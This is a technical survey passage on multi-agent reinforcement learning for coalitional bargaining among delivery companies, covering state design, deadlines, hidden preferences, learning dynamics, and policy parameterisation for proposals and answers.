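The bargaining rules determine whether the current round is a sufficient state. *Markovian Embeddings for Coalitional Bargaining Games* (Cipolina-Kun, 2023) compares ways of treating a coalition that an agent has already refused. If agents can propose it again and do not learn, they may cycle through the same proposals. Bachrach and colleagues' agents can also repeat proposals, but they learn from their rewards to avoid this. Cipolina-Kun prefers to forbid repetition, calling this the most natural rule and the most efficient way to reach agreement.

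Under this rule, each new proposer also comes from the agents that have not yet proposed. The state in Cipolina-Kun's analysis contains only the current proposer and the proposed coalition. Two histories of the three-carrier example show what is missing:

| | Company 1 proposed, without success | Company 2 proposed, without success | Company 3 can now propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| History A | All three | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 |
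| History B | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 | All three, or 2 and 3 |

After company 2's proposal, the state is the same in both histories. But the best coalition still available to company 3 is worth 0.24 in history A and 0.88 in history B. The current state therefore does not determine the probabilities of the next one:

P(next state | all states so far) ≠ P(next state | current state)

An agent that observed only the current state would learn a single policy for both situations.

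Cipolina-Kun restores the Markov property by adding the ordered record of all proposals and answers to the state. Such a growing body of information is called a filtration, and the enlarged process is called a Markovian embedding. The longer proof in the appendix mistakenly treats the joint probability of two successive states as independent of the record. The conclusion holds without that step, because the state already contains the whole record and so the record adds no further information.

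Including the history makes the state larger, and Cipolina-Kun points out that there are many ways to represent it. The restrictions on repeated coalitions and proposers do not require the order of events. Four yes-or-no entries can show which coalitions have failed, and three more can show which companies have proposed. If three of the four coalitions have failed, there are 4 possible sets of failures but 24 possible sequences. The order would matter if companies could return to old proposals while avoiding recent ones, as Cipolina-Kun suggests they might. The pseudocode shows the record to the responders but does not check for repeated proposals, so a programmer would have to add that restriction.

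Forbidding repetition also changes the companies' bargaining power. Cipolina-Kun leaves the split aside, but the split affects what counts as a repetition. If the rule covered only identical offers, a proposer could avoid it by changing the split slightly. If it covered the coalition under any split, a single refusal would rule out a coalition that might have produced gains.

Suppose the bargaining ends once everyone has proposed, and company 1 is about to answer company 2's proposal in history A. If company 1 refuses, company 3 can make the last proposal to company 1 and keep almost all of the 0.24. Company 1 should therefore accept even a tiny share from company 2, which could keep nearly all of the 0.76. Under Okada's rules, company 1 would insist on 0.352.

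*The Burning Coalition Bargaining Model* (Rogna, 2020) studies a related rule for three players, in which a refused coalition may disappear and the player who refused proposes next. When the coalition is certain to disappear, efficiency is harder to achieve than in models with discounting, so some of the gains can be lost even though the rule shortens negotiations.

### How much history to keep

Okada's rules do not require a record of earlier rounds, because every coalition remains available after a refusal and every company has the same chance of proposing next. Mak and colleagues nevertheless included one in the earlier design, *Coalitional Bargaining via Reinforcement Learning*. Its agents received a table with a row for each of the ten possible rounds, containing three shares and three answers. The later design dropped this record:

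| | Earlier design | Later design |
|---|---|---|
| Offers and answers in the state | All rounds so far | Current round only |
| Numbers in the state | 109 | 60 |
| Split | Always equal | Negotiated |
| γ | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Payoff after ten failed rounds | Zero | Estimated value of continuing |

The earlier design filled unused entries with −1, so an agent could distinguish a refusal from a missing answer. In the later design, a 0 can mean either one. This should do little harm, because one refusal defeats an offer whatever the later answers are.

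Dropping the record also limits the strategies agents can learn. With the full table, company 1 could punish company 2 for refusing a first-round offer by proposing a worse one in round 3. In the later design, company 1's action can depend on the round number but not on what company 2 did in an earlier round. This nearly imposes Okada's restriction to stationary strategies, which excludes equilibria based on rewards and punishments.

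The record becomes more valuable if preferences vary between negotiations. If company 2 refused 0.25 in the first round, company 1 would have evidence that company 2 is patient or has little need for a deal. In the later design, company 1 loses this evidence when the second round begins and may repeat the offer. The current round can therefore contain enough information to apply the rules but too little to bargain well.

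Garrido-Merchán shows that an agent's problem becomes partially observable if the other agents' policies depend on memories it cannot observe, even when those policies are fixed. For example, if company 2 held grudges, its behavior would look unpredictable to company 1 if company 1 saw only the current round.

### Deadlines and bootstrapping

Okada's bargaining game can continue forever, but a simulation needs a limit on the number of rounds. Mak and colleagues argued that the ten-round limit in their earlier design was acceptable because Okada had shown that players agree in the first round.

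However, Okada's argument requires a proposer who can adjust the split, and the earlier design imposed equal shares. With three carriers and a γ of 0.99, companies 1 and 2 would each value another round at about 0.374. If company 3 offered them 0.293 each, an equal share of the grand coalition's gain, they would refuse. Company 3 proposes in a third of first rounds, so a third of negotiations would continue to a second round.

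When the companies can negotiate the split, they do agree immediately, but the deadline still changes their payoffs, as it did with a γ of 0.99. At 0.95, the effect depends heavily on the number of rounds:

| Rounds remaining | Companies 1 and 2 each expect | Company 3 expects | Do companies 1 and 2 invite company 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.293 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.346 | 0.108 | No |
| 3 | 0.369 | 0.142 | Yes |
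| 4 | 0.370 | 0.060 | No |
| 5 | 0.392 | 0.097 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.373 | 0.133 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.372 | 0.057 | No |
| No deadline | 0.371 | 0.126 | 85% of the time |

As in the parliament example, each company expects a third of the gain before the last proposer is known. With two rounds remaining, company 3 therefore asks for 0.279, more than the 0.12 it adds, so the other two leave it out. This lowers its expected payoff, so with three rounds remaining it will accept a share small enough to make inviting it worthwhile.

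The same mechanism makes the choice of ten rounds important. With nine rounds remaining, company 3 asks for 0.119 and gets an invitation. With ten, it asks for 0.127 and the others exclude it whenever they propose. The extra round cuts its expected payoff by more than half. The companies' combined expected payoff is 0.80, compared with 0.868 without a deadline.

This sensitivity comes from everyone knowing exactly how many offers remain. *A Continuous-Time Model of Multilateral Bargaining* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013) keeps a fixed deadline but lets opportunities to make offers arrive at random times. Expected payoffs are then unique when strategies depend only on the current state, and they should change gradually as time runs out. The paper also shows that in convex games with a distant deadline and very patient players, varying how often each player can make offers produces exactly the payoffs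 in the core. The three-carrier game isn't convex, so this result does not cover it.

Albrecht and colleagues describe an alternative to a fixed last round, in which the game ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. If γ represents the risk of a breakdown in this way, a value of 0.95 gives the companies a 60% chance of still being able to negotiate after ten refusals. Stopping the simulation there with a payoff of zero would ignore this chance.

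The later design avoids this by bootstrapping, which means using an estimate of future rewards in place of rewards that the agent has not yet received. Mak and colleagues follow Pardo and colleagues, who recommended this in 2018 for simulations that end only because they reach a time limit. After a tenth refusal, the program moves to an imaginary round 11 and chooses a proposer at random. If the agent it is evaluating is not the proposer, the program asks the chosen company for an offer. A critic, which is a neural network that predicts future rewards, then estimates the value of the resulting state, v̂(s′). In place of its immediate reward alone, r, the agent receives:

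r + γv̂(s′)

If the critic correctly predicted the no-deadline payoffs of 0.371, 0.371 and 0.126, Company 3 would ask for 0.12 in round 10, as it does in every round of the game without a deadline. The same reasoning would apply to each earlier round, so the time limit would have no effect.

Small errors in the critic's estimates could still matter. If the critic estimated company 3's value at 0.130, companies 1 and 2 would exclude it in round 10, and its expected payoff at the start of that round would be only 0.059. If the estimate were 0.122, they would always invite it, and its expected payoff would be 0.136. Trained policies usually assign some probability to both choices, which should make the change less abrupt.

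The critic is also never trained directly on what follows round 11, because every negotiation ends by then. Later rounds within that limit also become rare in training once the agents learn to agree quickly. Mak and colleagues therefore start each training negotiation in a random round from 1 to 9, so the agents keep practising what to do after several refusals.

Bootstrapping is appropriate only when the time limit is artificial. If the lorries leave at six o'clock and no deal is possible afterwards, failing to agree by then is worth zero, so the agents should know how much time remains and bargain accordingly.

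## Ways to model preferences the other agents cannot see

Company 1 may be unable to predict how company 3 will answer an offer because nobody has computed what their coalition would gain, because company 1 doesn't know what company 3 can do, or because it doesn't know what company 3 wants. These gaps need different remedies, and only the last concerns preferences.

### Values, abilities and tastes

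More computation is enough to fill in missing coalition values, but a good estimate takes less computation. Before bargaining began, Mak and colleagues trained a neural network on one million examples to predict a coalition's total profit from the map.

Computation cannot make up for missing information about other agents' abilities. If company 1 has never learned whether company 3 owns refrigerated lorries, it cannot calculate what they would gain together. Georgios Chalkiadakis and Craig Boutilier studied agents in this position in 2004. Each agent knew its own capability and held beliefs about the others' capabilities, and all capabilities stayed fixed. In the delivery problem, a company's list of deliveries takes the place of its capability, but the list changes with every negotiation and everyone can see it.

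Private tastes do not change v. If the owner of company 3 dislikes company 1, the two companies would still gain 0.24 from better routes by working together. The dislike affects only which offers company 3 makes and accepts, so the other companies can learn about it only from those choices.

In Mak and colleagues' simulations, the agents could in principle have calculated most of what they didn't know about each other. Every company had the same kind of preferences, so company 1 could work out what any proposal was worth to company 3. It could not see company 3's current policy, but little else was private. Mak and colleagues classify their game as fully observable. They also recommend decentralised policies to keep sensitive information from competitors, although in their simulations every agent sees every customer's location.

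This classification assumes that the companies report their deliveries honestly. In their earlier paper, Mak and colleagues leave open whether a company could game the system by reporting "phantom" or "decoy" deliveries. If companies can do this, the public map shows only the deliveries they claim, and their true deliveries are private.

### A company with a private minimum

To give the three-carrier example a truly private preference, suppose that joining any coalition costs company 3 an amount m, perhaps because it must pay its drivers to learn new routes. The cost is either 0.02 or 0.08, with equal probability, and only company 3 knows which. Company 3 earns x − m if it joins for a share x and 0 if it stays out, so it needs a share of at least m to join.

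The characteristic function does not change. Company 3 still adds 0.12 to what companies 1 and 2 can gain as a pair. Subtracting its cost leaves 0.10 or 0.04, so including it is worthwhile in both cases.

Company 3 refuses any share below its minimum, and it may also refuse a higher share if bargaining can continue. In that case, it accepts a share x only if x − m ≥ γw₃(m), where w₃(m) is its continuation value when its minimum is m. It may therefore refuse 0.05 even when its minimum is 0.02.

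### Five models of hidden preferences

Researchers have several ways to represent such a company. The table lists them from the simplest to the most general.

| Model | What is hidden | What an agent's policy uses | What a solution requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic game with unobserved rewards | The others' rewards, which never vary | The public state | One equilibrium |
| Bayesian game | The others' types | The agent's own type | One equilibrium with a plan for every type |
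| Hidden-utility Markov game | A partner's reward function | The public state and, for an agent that adapts, the history | A trained partner for each sampled reward, then an agent trained against all of them |
| Partially observable stochastic game | Any part of the state, including types | All the agent's observations so far | A plan for every possible sequence of observations |
| Interactive POMDP | The state and the others' beliefs | The agent's beliefs about both | A nested decision problem for each candidate model of the others |

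If company 3's minimum were 0.08 in every negotiation, a standard stochastic game would be enough, since the other companies could adapt their policies to it in training. Even this simplest model can be hard to solve. A stochastic game with a single state is an ordinary game, and Albrecht and colleagues show that computing an approximate Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in a class for which no fast general method is known.

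Once the minimum varies, the same public state can lead to different answers. John Harsanyi's solution, published in 1967, was to treat the difference as a move by chance. In a Bayesian game, chance draws a type for each agent from a distribution that everyone knows, and each agent sees only its own type. A strategy gives an action for every type the agent might have. In equilibrium, each type of each agent maximises its expected payoff:

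sum over the others' types θ₋ᵢ of P(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) × uᵢ(own action, others' actions given θ₋ᵢ, θᵢ)

In the example, company 3's type is m and companies 1 and 2 have only one type each. Suppose company 1 makes the last possible offer, so that a refusal leaves everyone with nothing. Company 2 will then accept a share of zero, and company 1 has three sensible choices:

| Company 1's proposal | Chance of acceptance | Company 1 expects |
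|---|---|---|
| Pair with company 2 | 100% | 0.76 |
| All three, with 0.02 for company 3 | 50% | 0.43 |
| All three, with 0.08 for company 3 | 100% | 0.80 |

Company 1 offers 0.08, which gives company 3 a profit of 0.06 if its minimum is 0.02. Offering 0.02 is better only if company 1 is more than 93% sure that the minimum is 0.02, since 0.80/0.86 = 0.93.

The calculation grows quickly with the number of types. If each of the three companies had five possible types, there would be 125 combinations to average over. An agent with A actions and T types has Aᵀ possible plans.

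A basic Bayesian game also has no sequence of changing states. *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines Harsanyi's types with a stochastic game, which does have one, and with preferences over partners. Each pair of agents has a weight for how much one gains from working with the other, so the model can represent a company that dislikes a particular competitor. The learner sees the state but not its teammates' types. It estimates the types with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next.

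This model fits the delivery companies poorly because its teammates share a goal and it draws their types anew at every step, independently of their previous types given the current team and state. If company 3's minimum changed in this way, its last refusal would not help predict its next answer. A real company's costs usually stay the same for longer than one round of talks.

The hidden-utility Markov game comes from research on software that cooperates with people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a kitchen in the video game Overcooked, where two cooks make soup together. Onion soup is the efficient choice, but a human player might prefer tomatoes. An agent trained only with efficient partners kept adding onions and ruined the tomato soup.

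In their definition, one player maximises the public task reward, Rₜ, while the other maximises a reward, R_w, that only it can see. A solution is a Nash equilibrium between the two. To keep the possible rewards manageable, Yu and colleagues write each hidden reward as a weighted sum of events. Company 3's preferences fit this form well:

R_w = 1 × (share received) − m × (1 if company 3 joins, 0 if it does not)

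The method samples many sets of hidden reward weights, trains a partner for each and discards partners that behave alike. It then trains one adaptive agent against the rest. The compute it needs therefore depends on how many sets the designer samples.

Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy that depends only on the state, some hidden reward makes it part of an equilibrium. This result is fairly weak, because a reward of zero everywhere satisfies it by making every policy equally good. Hidden rewards can therefore represent any such behaviour, but an agent cannot tell from the behaviour which reward produced it.

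The partners' policies are also fixed before the adaptive agent starts training, which is a serious limitation for modeling bargaining. A company 3 with a minimum of 0.02 would never learn to refuse good offers to make its minimum seem higher. It could do so in a Bayesian game with several rounds, because its strategy must be the best reply to companies that draw conclusions from its refusals.

Partially observable stochastic games allow both hidden types and a sequence of rounds. Each agent receives its own observation of the state, and its policy can use everything it has observed so far. To write the example this way, we add m to the 60 numbers in Mak and colleagues' later design:

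- **State:** the 60 public numbers and m.
- **Observations:** company 3 sees all 61 numbers, while companies 1 and 2 see the public 60.
- **Start:** m is 0.02 or 0.08 with probability ½ each.
- **Transitions:** the public numbers change as before, and m stays the same.
- **Rewards:** companies 1 and 2 earn their shares, and company 3 earns its share minus m if it joins.

The number of possible plans is enormous. Suppose a responder can give one of two answers in each round and observes one of two things afterward. Over ten rounds, it needs an answer for each of 1,023 histories, which gives 2¹⁰²³ plans. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that planning for two agents with different observations is NEXP-complete, even if they share a reward, so no method can solve every such problem in polynomial time.

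Mak and colleagues suggest the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or dec-POMDP, for future work on imperfect information. In a standard dec-POMDP, all agents share one reward. Modelling companies that compete over a split requires the more general model, in which each agent has its own reward.

The interactive POMDP, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, describes the problem from one agent's point of view and adds that agent's beliefs about what the others believe. Company 3's best answer depends on what it thinks company 1 believes about m, since holding out is of little use if company 1 is already certain that the minimum is 0.02. Company 1 may in turn consider what company 3 thinks company 1 believes.

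In practice, the designer has to stop this regress at some depth. With M candidate models of the other agent at each level and a depth of l, the agent must solve on the order of Mˡ decision problems. Ten models and a depth of three give about 1,000 hard problems of planning under uncertainty.

### What a refusal reveals

Suppose company 1 offers company 3 a share of 0.05 in the first of two rounds, and company 3 accepts any share that covers its minimum. Two things could then happen:

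| First round | What it reveals | Company 1's best offer to company 3 in the last round | Company 1 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 3 refuses 0.05 | m = 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Company 3 accepts 0.05, but company 2 refuses its own share | m = 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

Mak and colleagues' later design keeps no record of the first round, so company 1 sees the same 60 numbers in both cases if it proposes again. It would normally offer 0.08, which is 0.06 more than necessary when company 3 has already accepted 0.05.

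The round number provides some of the lost information. If company 1 always offered 0.05 first and only company 3 ever refused, reaching the second round would show that the minimum was 0.08. Company 1 could then learn to offer 0.05 in round 1 and 0.08 in round 2 without memory. But another company may have made the first offer, or company 2 may have refused.

The training procedure weakens this clue further because many negotiations start in a later round. If one starts in round 5, nobody has refused anything yet, so the round number gives no information about m.

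These choices were reasonable in the original experiments, where the companies had no private minimums to discover. In the variant, a designer could restore the full table of offers and answers from the earlier design or use a recurrent network. If company 3 always answers straightforwardly, it is enough to add two numbers, the highest share it has refused and the lowest it has accepted.

Yu and colleagues likewise say that an adaptive policy should use the history of states and actions within an episode. More recently, in *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) use the hidden-utility game to train an agent whose input includes complete past episodes with the same partner. This record starts empty and grows as the two play, while the network's parameters stay fixed. They also extend the two-player setting to a football game in which an agent has two teammates with hidden rewards. Delivery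 companies that negotiate every week could use last week's refusals in the same way, provided their costs had not changed.

### What agents can learn without knowing others' payoffs

Learning agents do not have to solve any of these models explicitly. They can adjust their behaviour and may reach an equilibrium without finding out what the others want. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves a theorem that limits this approach.

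They call a learning process uncoupled if each agent's adjustments do not depend on the other agents' payoff functions. The rules in the theorem have the form

change in xᵢ = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ)

where xᵢ is agent i's current mix of actions, x contains everyone's mixes and uᵢ is the agent's own payoff function. No smooth, deterministic rule of this form converges in every game, and the failures include games with only one Nash equilibrium.

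Their proof uses three players in a ring, each of whom wants to choose a different action from the next player. In the only equilibrium, all three randomise. Player 1 is indifferent between its two actions when player 2 mixes them in a certain proportion, which depends on player 1's payoffs. The current play would then be the equilibrium for some possible payoffs of players 2 and 3.

Player 1 cannot rule those payoffs out, so it must keep its current mix even if that mix is wrong for the actual game. Nothing then moves it back towards the right mix, and the same applies to the other two players. Under the theorem's technical conditions, small departures from the equilibrium therefore grow instead of dying out.

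Uncoupled learning can still succeed in some games without contradicting the theorem. For example, fictitious play, in which each player responds to the others' average past behaviour, converges in zero-sum games and in games where everyone has the same interests. The delivery companies' independent learning is also uncoupled, but it uses random samples, so the theorem does not determine whether it will succeed.

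Randomness and memory get around the obstacle by turning learning into a search. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, give a rule that needs only the last two rounds:

1. If everyone did the same thing in both rounds, and your action was a best reply to the others', repeat it.
2. Otherwise, choose an action at random.

If the agents happen to play an equilibrium twice in a row, each finds it can't do better, and they all stay there. If they repeat any other combination, at least one of them starts searching again.

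This search is slow. If three companies each had ten possible policies and only one combination was an equilibrium, they would hit it by chance once in 1,000 rounds, and hitting it twice in a row would take about a million. The rule also requires an equilibrium without randomised choices. The stationary equilibrium of the original three-carrier game at a γ of 0.95 involves randomised choices, because companies 1 and 2 cannot both follow a fixed rule about inviting company 3.

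Yakov Babichenko showed in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria* (2012) that when agents see only their own actions and payoffs, no single finite-memory rule can lead them to an exact equilibrium in almost all games that have one without randomisation. But a finite-memory rule can lead them to an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone.

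### Private payoffs and one-bit signals

Two results from 2026 reach equilibrium with private payoffs by adding assumptions. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studies agents that play the same game indefinitely and see all past actions. Each sees only its own payoffs, which include random noise. In each round, an agent does the following:

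1. It updates its beliefs about the others' strategies and about its own average payoffs.
2. It draws one possibility from each set of beliefs at random.
3. It plays the best reply to that combination.

Kang proves that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. The agents only need to predict one another's actions, and they never learn one another's payoffs.

This also applies when the other agent is still learning. Its actions change as it learns, but its learning rule can stay the same. A rule that turns every possible history into an action is a single strategy, which an observer can try to identify.

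The assumptions are demanding. Each agent starts with a finite list of strategies the others might be using and a finite list of payoffs it might have itself, and these lists must include the actual strategies and payoffs. It must know what kind of noise affects its payoffs, and its observations must eventually rule out every possibility that would lead to a different decision. The theorem also excludes some games with strongly opposed interests. The agents do not need to know the others' payoffs partly because they start with a list that includes the others' actual strategies.

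Kang also bounds how much an agent loses before it has finished learning. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, its plan is within 2α + 4δ of the best reply to its beliefs about the others. α is the probability it still assigns to strategies that would mislead it, and δ is the corresponding probability for its own payoffs. If α is 0.05 and δ is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.14. Simulations of five two-player games with the language model Qwen 3.5-27B agreed with the theory's predictions.

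Company 3's task is easier in one respect, because it already knows its own minimum. But a coalition negotiation ends when the companies agree, which leaves few rounds to learn from. The theorem would fit better if the same companies negotiated repeatedly over similar deliveries.

Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, let agents send one another a very small amount of information. Their method applies to stochastic games in which each agent sees the state and its own rewards but not the others' actions or rewards. The agents explore in phases:

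1. Each agent picks a strategy at random and follows it for the whole phase, with occasional random actions.
2. It estimates how much it earned and how much its best reply would have earned.
3. If the difference exceeds its tolerance, it signals "discontent". Otherwise it signals "content" with a probability that rises with its earnings.
4. After many phases, each agent adopts the strategy it was using most often when everyone signalled "content".

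The randomness in step 3 lets the agents compare equilibria without revealing their payoffs. If the aim is to maximise total earnings, the probability that everyone signals "content" at an equilibrium is

ξ^(C − total earnings)

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 and C is a constant large enough to keep the probabilities valid. Equilibria with higher total earnings therefore win unanimous approval more often. Because the signals depend on the senders' payoffs, learning is no longer fully uncoupled.

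Suppose the original three-carrier game had two such equilibria, one in which all three companies earn 0.88 in total and one in which a pair earns 0.76. The theorem requires ξ to be below about 0.0031 to separate them reliably. Any one company could earn at most 0.88, so C would be 3 × 0.88 = 2.64. With ξ at 0.003, the companies would all approve the better equilibrium about once in 28,000 tries and the worse one about once in 55,000.

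They would also have to find those equilibria first. With two actions and 20 states, each company has about a million possible strategies, and the three companies have about 10¹⁸ combinations. The number of exploration phases in the theorem grows at least with the square of the number of combinations. Kiremitci and colleagues note that designers could restrict the strategies, but that this might worsen the result.

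Their guarantee concerns regret, meaning the total welfare lost over time compared with the best equilibrium. After T steps, the expected regret is at most

constant + constant × log T + constant × ε × T

where ε is the rate of random actions during exploration. The first two terms become negligible per step, but the last does not unless ε is very small. The proof also assumes that there is a single best equilibrium, that no strategy lies exactly on the border of an agent's tolerance, and that each phase is long enough for accurate estimates.

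The tolerance helps with games like the carriers', where an exact equilibrium may require randomised invitations, because a fixed plan can qualify if no company could gain much by deviating from it. However, the method relies on the companies following the signalling rule. Kiremitci and colleagues show that an agent can increase its own weight in the choice of equilibrium by using a smaller ξ than the others, and a company that cares only about its own share would be tempted to do so.

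## How a learner proposes a coalition, divides the gain and answers offers

When company 1 proposes, its network uses the 60 public numbers that describe the map and the state of the talks to choose a coalition and a split of the gain. It uses the same inputs to answer another company's offer. Mak and colleagues gave the network a separate set of outputs for each of these three decisions. During training, the company draws its actions at random with probabilities set by these outputs, so it sometimes tries actions it does not yet favour and learns what they earn.

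### Choosing partners

The map passes through two layers of 256 artificial neurons, and a final layer produces one number per company. The program converts each number into the probability of inviting that company, then draws yes or no separately for each one. In the equilibrium at a γ of 0.95, company 1 could invite company 2 every time and company 3 about 85% of the time, and the outputs can represent these probabilities exactly.

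Separate draws work less well when a company wants one partner and doesn't mind which. In Okada's example with an empty core, each proposer takes exactly one of two possible partners. Two independent 50% draws would name one partner half the time, both a quarter of the time and nobody a quarter of the time. In Mak and colleagues' calculation for a bot that acts at random, a proposer that names nobody else ends the negotiation, and everyone earns nothing. A trained company can avoid naming both or nobody by settling on one partner, but it can't alternate between the two.

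An autoregressive policy would remove the restriction by choosing partners in sequence, so that choosing company 2 could lower the probability of choosing company 3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such policies can be slower to sample and train. Mak and colleagues considered an autoregressive policy but preferred independent draws, which take less computation.

The choice of partners depends on the map alone, so company 1 can't learn to invite company 3 in some rounds and exclude it in others. This suits a game without a deadline but would work less well with a real deadline, because the best choice would then depend on the number of rounds left.

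### Drawing a split

The split comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of fractions that add up to 1. It has one parameter per company, αᵢ. With α₀ as their sum, *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) gives the average and variance of each fraction as:

average = αᵢ/α₀

variance = αᵢ(α₀ − αᵢ) / [α₀²(α₀ + 1)]

The ratios between the parameters therefore set the average offer, and their total sets how much the offers vary:

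| Parameters for companies 1, 2 and 3 | Average split | Standard deviation of company 1's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001, 1.001, 1.001 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 23.6 points |
| 1000, 1000, 1000 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.9 points |
| 464, 400, 136 | 46.4%, 40%, 13.6% | 1.6 points |
| 90, 5, 5 | 90%, 5%, 5% | 3.0 points |
| 10000, 10000, 1.001 | 50%, 50%, 0.005% | 0.4 points |

The top row describes a company that tries almost any split, and the second row describes one that reliably offers equal shares. The third row is centred on the equilibrium offer. Mak and colleagues use the last row as their example of company 1 wanting to work with company 2 alone.

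The network adds 1.001 to its outputs to keep the distribution single-peaked. After training, a company can propose the peak instead of drawing a proposal at random. A company left out of the coalition gets a parameter of exactly 1.001, which makes its share negligible only if the other parameters are large. With parameters of 10, 10 and 1.001, the excluded company's share would average 4.8%. Nobody would receive that part of the gain during training unless the program rescaled the other shares.

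Responders with firm thresholds often reject random offers. If company 2 refuses anything below 40% and company 3 refuses anything below 13.6%, draws from the third row would satisfy both only about a fifth of the time. Company 1 can offer a margin above the thresholds or raise all three parameters so that its offers vary less. It can't hold company 3's share steady while experimenting with company 2's, because once the average split is fixed, a single number, α₀, controls the variation in every share.

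In their earlier design, Mak and colleagues drew three numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and converted them into fractions with a softmax function. The program then overrode these fractions to force equal shares. One weakness is that many draws describe the same offer, since adding 1 to all three numbers leaves the fractions unchanged. *A Prescriptive Dirichlet Power Allocation Policy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares the Gaussian method with a Dirichlet one on a problem of dividing power between sources. It shows that the Gaussian method gives biased and noisier updates, and that the Dirichlet method learns faster and depends less on the exact training settings.

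### Whole units and standing demands

Bachrach and colleagues had the proposer choose the team and divide the reward in a single choice. The proposer divides a whole number of reward units among all the agents, and everyone with a positive share belongs to the team. An offer of (4, 3, 0) invites company 2 and leaves out company 3. The proposer can therefore switch from one partner to the other without first proposing a team that includes both or neither.

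But the number of possible offers grows quickly with the number of agents and units. Seven units can be divided among three agents in 36 ways and among five agents in 330 ways, while 20 units can be divided among five agents in 10,626 ways. Using fewer units makes the offers coarser, which can change who gets invited. If company 1 had to divide the gain of all three companies into seven units, each unit would be worth 0.126. At the equilibrium thresholds, company 1 would give company 2 three units and company 3 one, and keep 0.377. In a pair with company 2, each unit would be worth 0.109, and company 2 would need four of them, leaving company 1 with 0.326. Company 1 would therefore always invite company 3, whereas with finer shares it is indifferent between inviting company 3 and leaving it out.

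Chen, Yang and Su (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning with emergent communication for coalitional negotiation games*, kept the rule that a positive share means membership. With each split, their proposer also sends one of 125 messages, each made of three symbols from an alphabet of five. Coarse choices remain common in more recent work. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026), each country proposes two terms to every other country and sets each at 0, 0.5 or 1. With four countries, a proposer has 729 possible actions.

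Bachrach and colleagues also built a version without proposers. Agents walk around a 15-by-15 grid and form a team by standing in the same coloured patch. Each agent sets a demand, the smallest number of units it will accept. The agents in a patch make a deal when they have enough combined weight and their demands add up to no more than the reward.

In one example, the required weight is 15 and the reward is 7 units. Agents with weights 7 and 8 stand together and demand 3 and 4 units, so they have a deal. Agents with weights 6 and 9 also have enough weight, but each demands 4, so one of them would have to lower its demand. A demand works as both an offer and an acceptance rule. If two agents each demand 3, they close the deal but waste the unclaimed unit.

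### Learning when to accept

To answer an offer, the network outputs a single number, which the program converts into a probability of accepting. In theory, a company should accept any share worth at least its discounted continuation value, but the network has no separate output for that value. It has to learn from experience the smallest share it should accept.

Experience is a noisy guide. In the equilibrium at a γ of 0.95, a refusal by company 3 leads to one of three results, after discounting:

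- 0.167 if it becomes the next proposer (33%)
- 0.114 if another company proposes and invites it (56%)
- nothing if another company leaves it out (10%)

The average is 0.120 and the standard deviation is about 0.047, so even after 100 refusals, company 3's estimate of the average would typically be off by about 0.005. The average also changes during training as the other companies adjust their policies.

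The rules of the system determine what happens after a refusal. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), a joint plan binds the agents only if all of them commit to it. If any agent refuses, each one immediately chooses its own action, so it has to learn what that action would earn rather than what another round of offers would bring.

*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) involves the same three decisions as the delivery game: choosing a partner, making an offer and answering it. Its proposer compares the expected final payoffs of possible offers, assuming that everyone plays optimally afterwards. That calculation requires knowledge of everyone's payoffs, which the delivery companies do not have.

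### Comparing an answer with its alternative

A company's result also depends on the other companies' answers. Company 3, for example, should refuse an offer of 0.088 if another round is worth 0.120 to it. But if company 2 rejects the proposal, company 3's answer makes no difference, and training should neither encourage nor discourage that answer.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, developed a baseline that makes this distinction. A critic, the network that predicts future rewards, estimates what the agent would earn from each of its possible actions while the other agents' actions stay fixed. The baseline is the average of those estimates, weighted by the agent's current probabilities:

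advantage = Q(state, own action, others' actions) − sum over own possible actions a′ of π(a′) × Q(state, a′, others' actions)

Q is the critic's estimate of the return. If company 3 currently accepts such offers half the time, the calculation gives:

| Company 2's answer | Company 3 earns by accepting | Company 3 earns by refusing | Baseline | Advantage of accepting | Advantage of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
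| Accepts | 0.088 | 0.120 | 0.104 | −0.016 | +0.016 |
| Refuses | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary baseline would also average over company 2's answers. If company 2 also accepted half the time, that baseline would be 0.112. Accepting would then get a credit of 0.008 when company 2 refused and a penalty of 0.024 when company 2 accepted. The average adjustment is the same with either baseline, but the counterfactual one removes the variation that comes from company 2.

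Foerster and colleagues designed the method for teams that share one reward, which makes it hard to tell which member helped. They tested it on battles in the video game StarCraft. The delivery companies have separate rewards, so Mak and colleagues use a critic that estimates each company's return separately.

Foerster and colleagues also assumed that agents act simultaneously, whereas the companies answer in turn. If company 3 refuses first, company 2's later answer has no effect, yet the baseline uses that answer as if the offer had still been open. With two responders and an accurate critic, this can change the size of company 3's update but not its direction.

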